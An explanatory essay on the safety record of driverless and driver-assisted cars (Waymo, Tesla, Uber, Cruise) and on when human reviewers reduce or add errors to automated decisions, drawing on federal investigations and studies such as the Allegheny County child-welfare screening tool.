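A car can break an important safety rule many times without hitting anyone. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymos were driving past stopped school buses while children got on or off. The cars slowed or stopped for the bus, then carried on. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company says it updated the software on 17 November and that its cars were now better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month,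 after Waymo said it had made the update. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused.

In December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, for more than 3,000 cars that had already downloaded the fix. Its cars continued to commit school bus safety violations, including one in January 2026 in which a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. Austin's school district has documented at least 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

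On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update worked, because most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified came after the update. The update may still have helped, since Waymo was driving more miles by then and more people were watching for violations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

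Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, disputes Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers around school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he roughly estimates that its record was perhaps ten times worse than theirs. Settling the question would require counting how often Waymos and other cars in Austin meet a stopped bus. Still, a fleet could easily be much safer than people at junctions but worse around school buses, since drivers meet far more junctions.

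Another weakness appeared on 20 December 2025, when a power cut across much of San Francisco put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they have understood the situation. So many cars asked at once that some waited in the road for an answer, adding to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service. Human drivers might also have handled those junctions badly, but they wouldn't have depended on a shared remote service.

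Such stoppages rarely injure anyone directly, so they hardly affect crash figures, but they can delay an ambulance. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones In the Process*, describes a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

The collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 looks more like an ordinary crash involving a human driver. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and hurried across the road from between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone braked but hit her. She had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by federal crash investigators.

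Waymo says the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph estimate comes from Waymo's own model and is based on a driver already going 17 mph. A careful parent passing a line of cars outside a school might have been going slower. The investigators haven't yet decided what caused the crash. Even if they find that the car was going too fast for the conditions, Waymo's record with pedestrians would still be very good, with seven injury crashes by June 2026 compared with 93 expected from human drivers.

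### One fault in thousands of cars

When a person misunderstands a traffic rule, it usually affects one car, whereas an error in Waymo's software is present in every car running that software. Suppose 4,000 cars each meet one stopped school bus a day. If 1% of human drivers pass the bus illegally, there will be about 40 violations a day, by drivers who have little in common. If a driverless fleet's software fails at 1% of buses, there will also be about 40, but they will probably share a cause, such as a particular road layout, so they will keep happening wherever cars meet that layout until someone fixes the software.

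A good software update could cut those 40 violations to almost none overnight, which no driving lesson could do for 4,000 people, but a bad update could make them far more common just as quickly. Updates can also fail to solve the problem. Koopman notes that Waymo's cars repeated the violation after the company thought it had fixed it, while only 2% of drivers caught by Austin's school bus cameras offend again.

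Waymo's trouble with roadworks followed a similar course. After its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in early November 2026, the company recalled all 4,488 of them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a second recall that day because the cars didn't always stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that Waymo has no final fix yet. The company's pause on freeway rides also applies to every car at once, and it removes the danger even if nobody understands the fault.

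Shared software also makes past mileage a less certain guide to future safety. The confidence intervals for Waymo's crash rates are calculated as if crashes were separate accidents that happen at a steady rate, but a software update can change that rate for the whole fleet. Koopman points out that if the school bus fault had always been there, Waymo had not found and fixed it despite its testing and many millions of miles of driving. If an update introduced the fault, the earlier miles were driven by different software and couldn't have revealed it.

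## What happens when people supervise or assist a self-driving car?

The Waymo cars in the crash comparisons had nobody at the wheel, though they could send requests for advice to remote assistants. A driver using driver assistance has to supervise the car throughout. In both arrangements, the person is there to catch errors but sometimes misses or causes one.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

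When a driver steers by hand, the car starts to drift within seconds if he stops paying attention, which reminds him to watch the road. With driver assistance, he can look away for much longer and usually nothing happens. Psychologists call the resulting lapse in attention automation complacency. People are more likely to miss a system's failures when it rarely fails. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal report on a death in Tempe, Arizona, cites evidence of automation complacency among air traffic controllers, pilots and people monitoring industrial systems.

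Better software may therefore improve safety less than expected. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and the driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 10,000 miles. If engineers cut the mistakes to one every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%, one still gets through every 10,000 miles.

Researchers usually measure takeover times by sounding an alarm, often in a driving simulator, and timing how long people need to take control. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 260 feet. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

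Those times are measured from an alarm, which a driver using Level 2 automation may never get. Software that has failed to detect a stopped lorry can't warn the driver about it. The driver has to see the lorry, realise that the car isn't going to brake, and act.

### Does driver assistance prevent crashes?

IIHS (2024) found little evidence that driver assistance prevents crashes. The clearest data come from older Nissan and BMW models. Some had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, and others also had driver assistance. Emergency braking, which acts only when a crash seems close, clearly helped. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and a collision warning had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's driver assistance did not reduce claims further.

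Police records looked more favourable because Rogues with driver assistance crashed less often, but something else about those cars or their owners probably explains the difference. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with emergency braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often, and those that also had driver assistance did so 62% less often. The extra reduction was as large on slow roads, where people have little reason to switch driver assistance on, as on fast ones. Headlights are one possible explanation, since Rogues with driver assistance were more likely to have good ones and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

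The insurance claims and police records didn't show whether the system was on when a car crashed, so they could miss a modest benefit. All the cars were from 2019 or earlier, and newer systems may do better. Cars can have sensors and automatic braking without driver assistance, so the evidence is good enough to reject the idea that driver assistance must be safer because it includes them.

### A month in a Volvo or a Tesla

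One possible reason for the missing benefit is that drivers take advantage of the system to do other things. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks and filmed them. The table shows the share of highway time they spent on distractions that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers analysed three groups separately.

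| Drivers | By hand, weeks 1–2 | With driver assistance, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | With driver assistance, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 before the updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| 10 after the first update | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| 9 after both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The first two groups seem to have been careful with the system at the start and then grown used to it. The third group was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. The second update may not have caused this difference, because the researchers had also changed whom they recruited and how they trained them. The third group's training stressed the system's benefits, while the earlier training had put more weight on its limits.

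The second group used driver assistance for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so one long meal could have noticeably changed its result. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and some may have done so because they already wanted to eat or use a phone. The study is less reliable on how much extra distraction the system causes than on whether people do other things while it is on.

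Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study of 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. The car checked for attention by measuring small turning forces on the steering wheel. In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. About half the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel.

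Over the month, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, but escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to stop the warnings by nudging the wheel, which worked whether or not they had looked at the road. Around the time of a reminder, they also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than they had at first. Tesla has since begun using a camera to monitor drivers, so these numbers may not apply to its newer cars.

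### Crashes with Tesla's software switched on

Federal investigators are looking into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) gives drivers enough warning when its cameras can't see properly. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and it relies on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that an updated detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine.

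NHTSA escalated the investigation in March 2026, and it now covers 3.2 million cars, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. NHTSA wrote in a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired the software, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

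Two other federal inquiries into FSD were open in March, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. One concerns how Tesla reports crashes. The other, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*. In six of the crashes, cars entered a junction on a red light.

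NHTSA found that Teslas that slowed down unexpectedly posed little danger to drivers, and closed its four-year-old inquiry in July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Those slowdowns were false positives, which a driver can usually correct by pressing the accelerator, whereas a driver has much less time to react when the car misses a red light.

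A death in a crash involving driver assistance may not be the software's fault. NHTSA opened nearly 50 special investigations between 2016 and June 2026 into crashes of Teslas whose driver assistance may have been on, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). One concerned a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators later found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which suggests that the software wasn't to blame, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

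More reports followed in the autumn. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed Phillip Eastman. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three others in federal records. Parts of the records are blacked out, so outsiders can't easily tell what the software or the driver did.

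People outside Tesla also can't turn these counts into a reliable crash rate, because they don't know how many miles people drive with each system on, or on what kinds of road. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD, with Autopilot and with neither.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The best-documented failure of human supervision happened in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018. Uber was testing self-driving software in a Volvo SUV, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, crossed the road ahead of it, away from any crossing, pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did:

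| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Predicted no path into the car's way |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Assumed it was stationary |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Assumed it was stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, alternately | Switched between those two predictions |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Assumed it was stationary, then moving along the next lane |
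| 1.5 | An unknown object | Saw it partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Predicted a collision and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

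Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false positives would make the car brake violently for nothing. The software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the wait began. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within Uber's limit on braking, the software would not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator to prevent the false negatives that this design allowed.

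Vasquez looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. Earlier in the trip, Vasquez had taken control within three seconds of an alarm, so she could respond quickly when prompted.

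Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. These switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With its emergency braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car would either avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow greatly before hitting it.

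Uber had also weakened the human safeguard. About five months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and that person also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and nobody there seems to have checked on Vasquez. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and on the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

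The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It cited Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly affected by methamphetamine, as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). A court could later reduce the offence to a misdemeanour, LAist reports.

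### Advice from a distance

Remote assistants only advise the software, whereas a remote driver operates the car over a network connection. An assistant who responds late to a stopped car may only hold up traffic, but a remote driver who sees the road even a fraction of a second late may hit something.

Advice can still turn a correct decision into a wrong one. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

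*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes a mistake by a remote assistant for a self-driving Waymo. The car sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind followed it. Nobody was hurt. The investigators haven't yet determined why the assistant answered incorrectly.

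The car would have committed no violation if the software had kept it stopped until the bus moved off. The software had stopped for the right reason, but it was uncertain enough to send a question to a human assistant, and it then gave the assistant's answer more weight than its own camera data. People were driving the other five vehicles that passed the bus that morning, so human judgement on the street was no better. But one assistant's mistake doesn't show that assistants do more harm than good. To judge that, we would need to know how often their answers are right, including when the software alone would have driven on.

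A Cruise car's collision with a pedestrian in October 2023 shows the danger of a self-driving car acting before anyone has checked. The car stopped after hitting her, but its software didn't detect that she was underneath, so the car pulled over and dragged her at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

After a collision, a self-driving car can often stay still for a minute while a person looks at the video. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after collisions. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise later admitted sending federal regulators a report that left out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

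### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often these people step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies replied that their software can drive safely without help and would ignore dangerous or outdated advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its car "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo wrote that its software can reject suggestions, but in Austin the software did not reject a wrong one.

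Waymo has one assistant on duty for every 43 cars, so if each assistant handles one car at a time, no more than about 2% of the fleet can be getting help at any moment. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said in 2023 that its cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Neither figure shows how many requests concerned safety rather than, say, a blocked driveway.

The companies did disclose some signal delays. The figures below are for one direction, so an exchange takes roughly twice as long, plus the time the person needs to think.

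| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 for staff in the United States, 250 for staff overseas |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to person, 80 from person to car |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 feet in that time. Nobody has established a safe limit on the delay when advising a car remotely. Several companies said their cars would usually pull over if the connection failed or became too slow. That is a reasonable safeguard as long as the car can find somewhere safe to stop without help.

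Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. All the other companies required an American licence, except for a few Motional staff who couldn't get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office argues that people who advise cars on American roads should have passed an American driving test. Waymo says the quality of the network matters more than distance, though its figures show longer delays with assistants abroad.

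The Austin incident is weak evidence for either of Markey's concerns. The assistant was in Michigan, and because the car was standing still, a quarter-second delay would hardly have mattered. A clearer picture of the bus or a second opinion might have helped more than a shorter delay.

### Tesla's remote drivers and robotaxis

Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can also drive its robotaxis, at up to 10 mph. At least two of the cars have crashed while staff were driving them remotely, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Both crashes were in Austin, with a safety monitor in the car and no passengers. In July 2025 a monitor asked for help, and the remote driver sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote driver hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The low speed limit probably kept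 the damage small. We can't tell from two crashes how risky remote driving is without knowing how often staff do it.

Estimates of how often Tesla's supervised robotaxis crash are also unreliable. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports the best-known estimate, which comes from Electrek. Electrek divided about 800,000 paid miles by the 14 crashes Tesla had recorded in Austin by January 2026, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. That would be nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers.

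If "paid miles" leaves out driving between customers, the cars had travelled further than Electrek assumed. With one unpaid mile for every two paid ones, for example, the rate would be one crash every 86,000 miles. The count also includes crashes that many human drivers would never report, such as one in which a Tesla backed into an object at 1 mph and another in which a Tesla was stationary when it and a bus collided. Even if the mileage is right, 14 crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

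Monitors may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused alone. Electrek's figure can't include those crashes, which would bias the estimate in the other direction. The figure measures how the software and the monitor perform together, so it could make the software look either worse or better than it is.

Tesla is now removing the human supervisor from some cars. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Nobody inside can therefore brake if a Cybercab speeds. NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis, which number about 1,000, speed in school zones, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

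## When does adding a person reduce errors, and when does it add them?

Adding a person reduces errors only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. A safety monitor can stop a robotaxi before it hits something, but a remote assistant can turn a car's correct decision into a wrong one, as happened in Austin. Even someone who is good at the task may not reduce errors if the machine is accurate, because it makes few mistakes for them to correct and they may wrongly override some of its correct decisions.

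### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a machine errs in a share e of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but spoils a share w of its right answers. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a human reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. The reviewer removes 20 errors and adds 28 or 29, so the total rises to 58 or 59. This reviewer is about 13 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but would have to be 19 times as likely to keep errors from rising, because the machine gives 19 right answers for every wrong one.

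Each of the other rows below changes one number from that example. The figures are averages, so they include fractions.

| | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Machine wrong in 10% of cases | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| Machine wrong in 1% of cases | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |
| Reviewer corrects 80% of errors | 50 | 40 | 28.5 | 38.5 |
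| Reviewer spoils 1% of right answers | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 |

The same reviewer reduces errors when the machine is wrong 10% of the time but more than triples them when it is wrong 1% of the time. Adding the reviewer makes no difference when the machine's error rate is w / (c + w), or about 7%, where c is the share of the machine's errors the reviewer corrects and w is the share of its correct answers the reviewer wrongly changes. A reviewer who used to reduce errors can therefore start adding them after a software upgrade, even if the reviewer is as accurate as before.

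A review that adds errors can still be worth having if it prevents the more harmful kind. Suppose the machine's 50 errors are 20 false negatives and 30 false positives, and the reviewer corrects 40% of each, leaving 12 false negatives and 18 false positives. The reviewer is also cautious, so the 28.5 correct answers they wrongly change all become false positives, bringing that total to 46.5. The number of errors rises from 50 to 58.5, but if a false negative does ten units of harm and a false positive does one, the total harm falls from 230 units to 166.5.

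The result depends on which of the machine's correct answers the reviewer overturns. If eight of those answers were warnings of real danger, the harm would total 238.5 units, and the agency would do better without the review.

### When both fail on the same case

The share of errors a reviewer corrects depends on how often they are right about the cases the machine gets wrong, which may be much harder than the rest. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 100 are blurred. Software classifies each photograph as showing a particular person or not, and gets 45 of the blurred ones and 5 of the clear ones wrong. A reviewer working alone is right about 94% of the clear photographs and 54% of the blurred ones, or 90% overall.

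The reviewer gives the right answer for only 29 of the software's 50 errors, because most of those errors are on blurred photographs, where the reviewer does little better than chance. If the reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the software's, the number would be 45. An agency that tested its reviewers on ordinary photographs would therefore greatly overestimate how many of the software's mistakes they could catch. Face-matching experiments suggest that people do tend to struggle with the same pairs of faces as the software.

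Reviewers may also share the machine's errors because they see the same faulty data, as in Michigan's benefit-fraud cases.

Adding a person helps much more when the person and the AI make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and machines made systematically different errors that partly cancelled out.

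### What makes a reviewer more useful

Reviewers are most likely to correct a machine when they have information it lacks. A child-welfare worker can read what a caller said today about a child, while the software may have only the family's history. But people can misuse extra information, as the bail judges did when they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address.

Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong, or they could make the same bad override for years. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, report that hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, didn't learn what happened to the families whose cases they had decided.

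According to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), time pressure and complicated tasks can make people rely too much on software. People question the software more when they expect to answer for their decisions.

Rare errors are especially hard for people to catch, as when a driver supervises a reliable self-driving car. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. Operators also have to take over when the system fails, though they may have lost the skills they need through lack of practice. And people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment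 in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about checking a machine mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't cure it. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias, and working in teams didn't reliably prevent it either.

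### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to act on a false alarm despite evidence against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast this with algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes. A reviewer might reject a good forecast because last week's was wrong, even if their own forecasts are wrong more often.

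In the formula, automation bias mainly reduces the share of errors that a reviewer corrects, while algorithm aversion increases the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If the reviewer accepts every answer, the agency pays for a person but gets the same error rate as the machine alone. This can be worse than having the person decide alone, if they accept machine errors that they wouldn't have made themselves.

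Telling staff to trust the machine less may not help, because they will probably correct more of its errors but also overrule more of its right answers. The effect depends on whether they can tell its errors from its right answers.

Whether people more often trust software too much or too little may depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where someone could in principle find the right answer at the time. Most work on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will miss court. Even the best forecasts of what people will do are often wrong, so users see many errors. But the same person can make both mistakes, as did the volunteers who compared faces with help from software.

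### What 106 experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They found 106 suitable experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 results. They put these results on a common scale using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a number of standard deviations.

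| People and AI together, compared with | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever did better alone, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Whichever did better alone, in creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
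| AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In this study, people usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Someone could therefore cite it accurately to say either that AI "helps" people or that people make AI worse. The comparison with people alone is often more relevant for courts, where the law doesn't let software decide alone, while the comparison with the machine alone matters more for a driverless car.

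However, where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In both tasks below, the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
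| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% |

The AI made 27 errors per 100 cases in both tasks, so its error rate can't explain the difference. With birds, people reduced the errors to 10, so they must have corrected at least 17. With hotel reviews, errors rose to 31, so people must have changed at least 4 of the AI's 73 right answers to wrong ones. The two experiments show how much a reviewer's ability can matter when the AI is equally accurate, but they can't prove that skill explains the whole pattern.

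Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging because researchers have worked hard on both.

The overall average is a poor guide to any particular system, because almost all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, and many participants were online workers or students. Choosing the better of the person or the AI after seeing the results also makes the comparison slightly too strict, because the better one may have been partly lucky. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the study provides little evidence about other arrangements.

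The experiments also predate today's much stronger models. If a new model outperforms people at a task they used to do better, the result is likely to shift from the table's favourable row towards the unfavourable one. People may still help if they have information that the model lacks.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used information of this kind to catch mistakes in real cases. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, but hotline staff decide which other reports, mostly of neglect, to investigate. They have to weigh the risk of missing a child in danger against the harm of an unnecessary investigation. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) notes that such an investigation can be intrusive and damaging for a family.

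In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for risk of entering foster care was 18 or more, the software marked an investigation as mandatory, though staff could skip it with a supervisor's approval.

A fault then made the software read some records as zero, so staff saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared these with the correct scores, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

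Staff changed their decisions when the tool arrived. They still sent about 45% of reports for investigation, but these included more of the reports whose correct score was high and fewer of those whose correct score was low. Staff also noticed many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. After visiting the families, investigators opened cases for more than half of the underestimated reports and 15% of the others. The investigators never saw the scores, so this is good evidence that staff had recognised real problems.

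Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. When the software wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory, they overrode it 43% of the time. But they overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, so they must have overridden many correct ones too. Not all of those overrides were mistakes, because a high score doesn't always justify an investigation, for example if someone has recently investigated the same family.

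Conditions in Allegheny County were unusually favourable. Staff could read the original records, so they could see information that the software had counted as zero. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether newer staff would do as well. The study is weaker evidence that people could spot a flaw in the model itself, such as giving too much weight to old records, because the records would look correct.

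### Who reduced the racial gap?

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's choices with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
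|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap would have been much larger without staff. But the simulated rule would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, compared with 47% under the staff, so its lower threshold may explain some of the difference. The county also never intended the tool to decide alone.

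Stapleton and colleagues couldn't establish whether the tool alone or staff who used it were more accurate. In their first analysis, the tool was 4.5 percentage points more accurate, but after the county sent them corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate. The correction barely changed the racial gaps. Even a stable accuracy figure would be hard to interpret, because the measure of accuracy is whether a child later entered foster care, which partly depends on whether anyone investigated.

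Rittenhouse and colleagues instead studied the tool's introduction, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before then, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among the highest-risk reports, for which the software usually made investigation the default.

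The share of reports missed also fell, from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. A report counted as missed if staff didn't investigate it but a child entered foster care within six months. Investigations that found no confirmed maltreatment fell by 18% for both groups.

These results are encouraging, but two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, and a comparison over time can't fully rule out other causes. The overall racial gap in investigations grew again in later years, though the reduction among high-risk reports lasted.

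The two studies are compatible. Staff seem to have reduced the disparity that the tool would have produced alone, while the tool, and probably its default for high-risk reports, reduced some of the disparity in the staff's own decisions.

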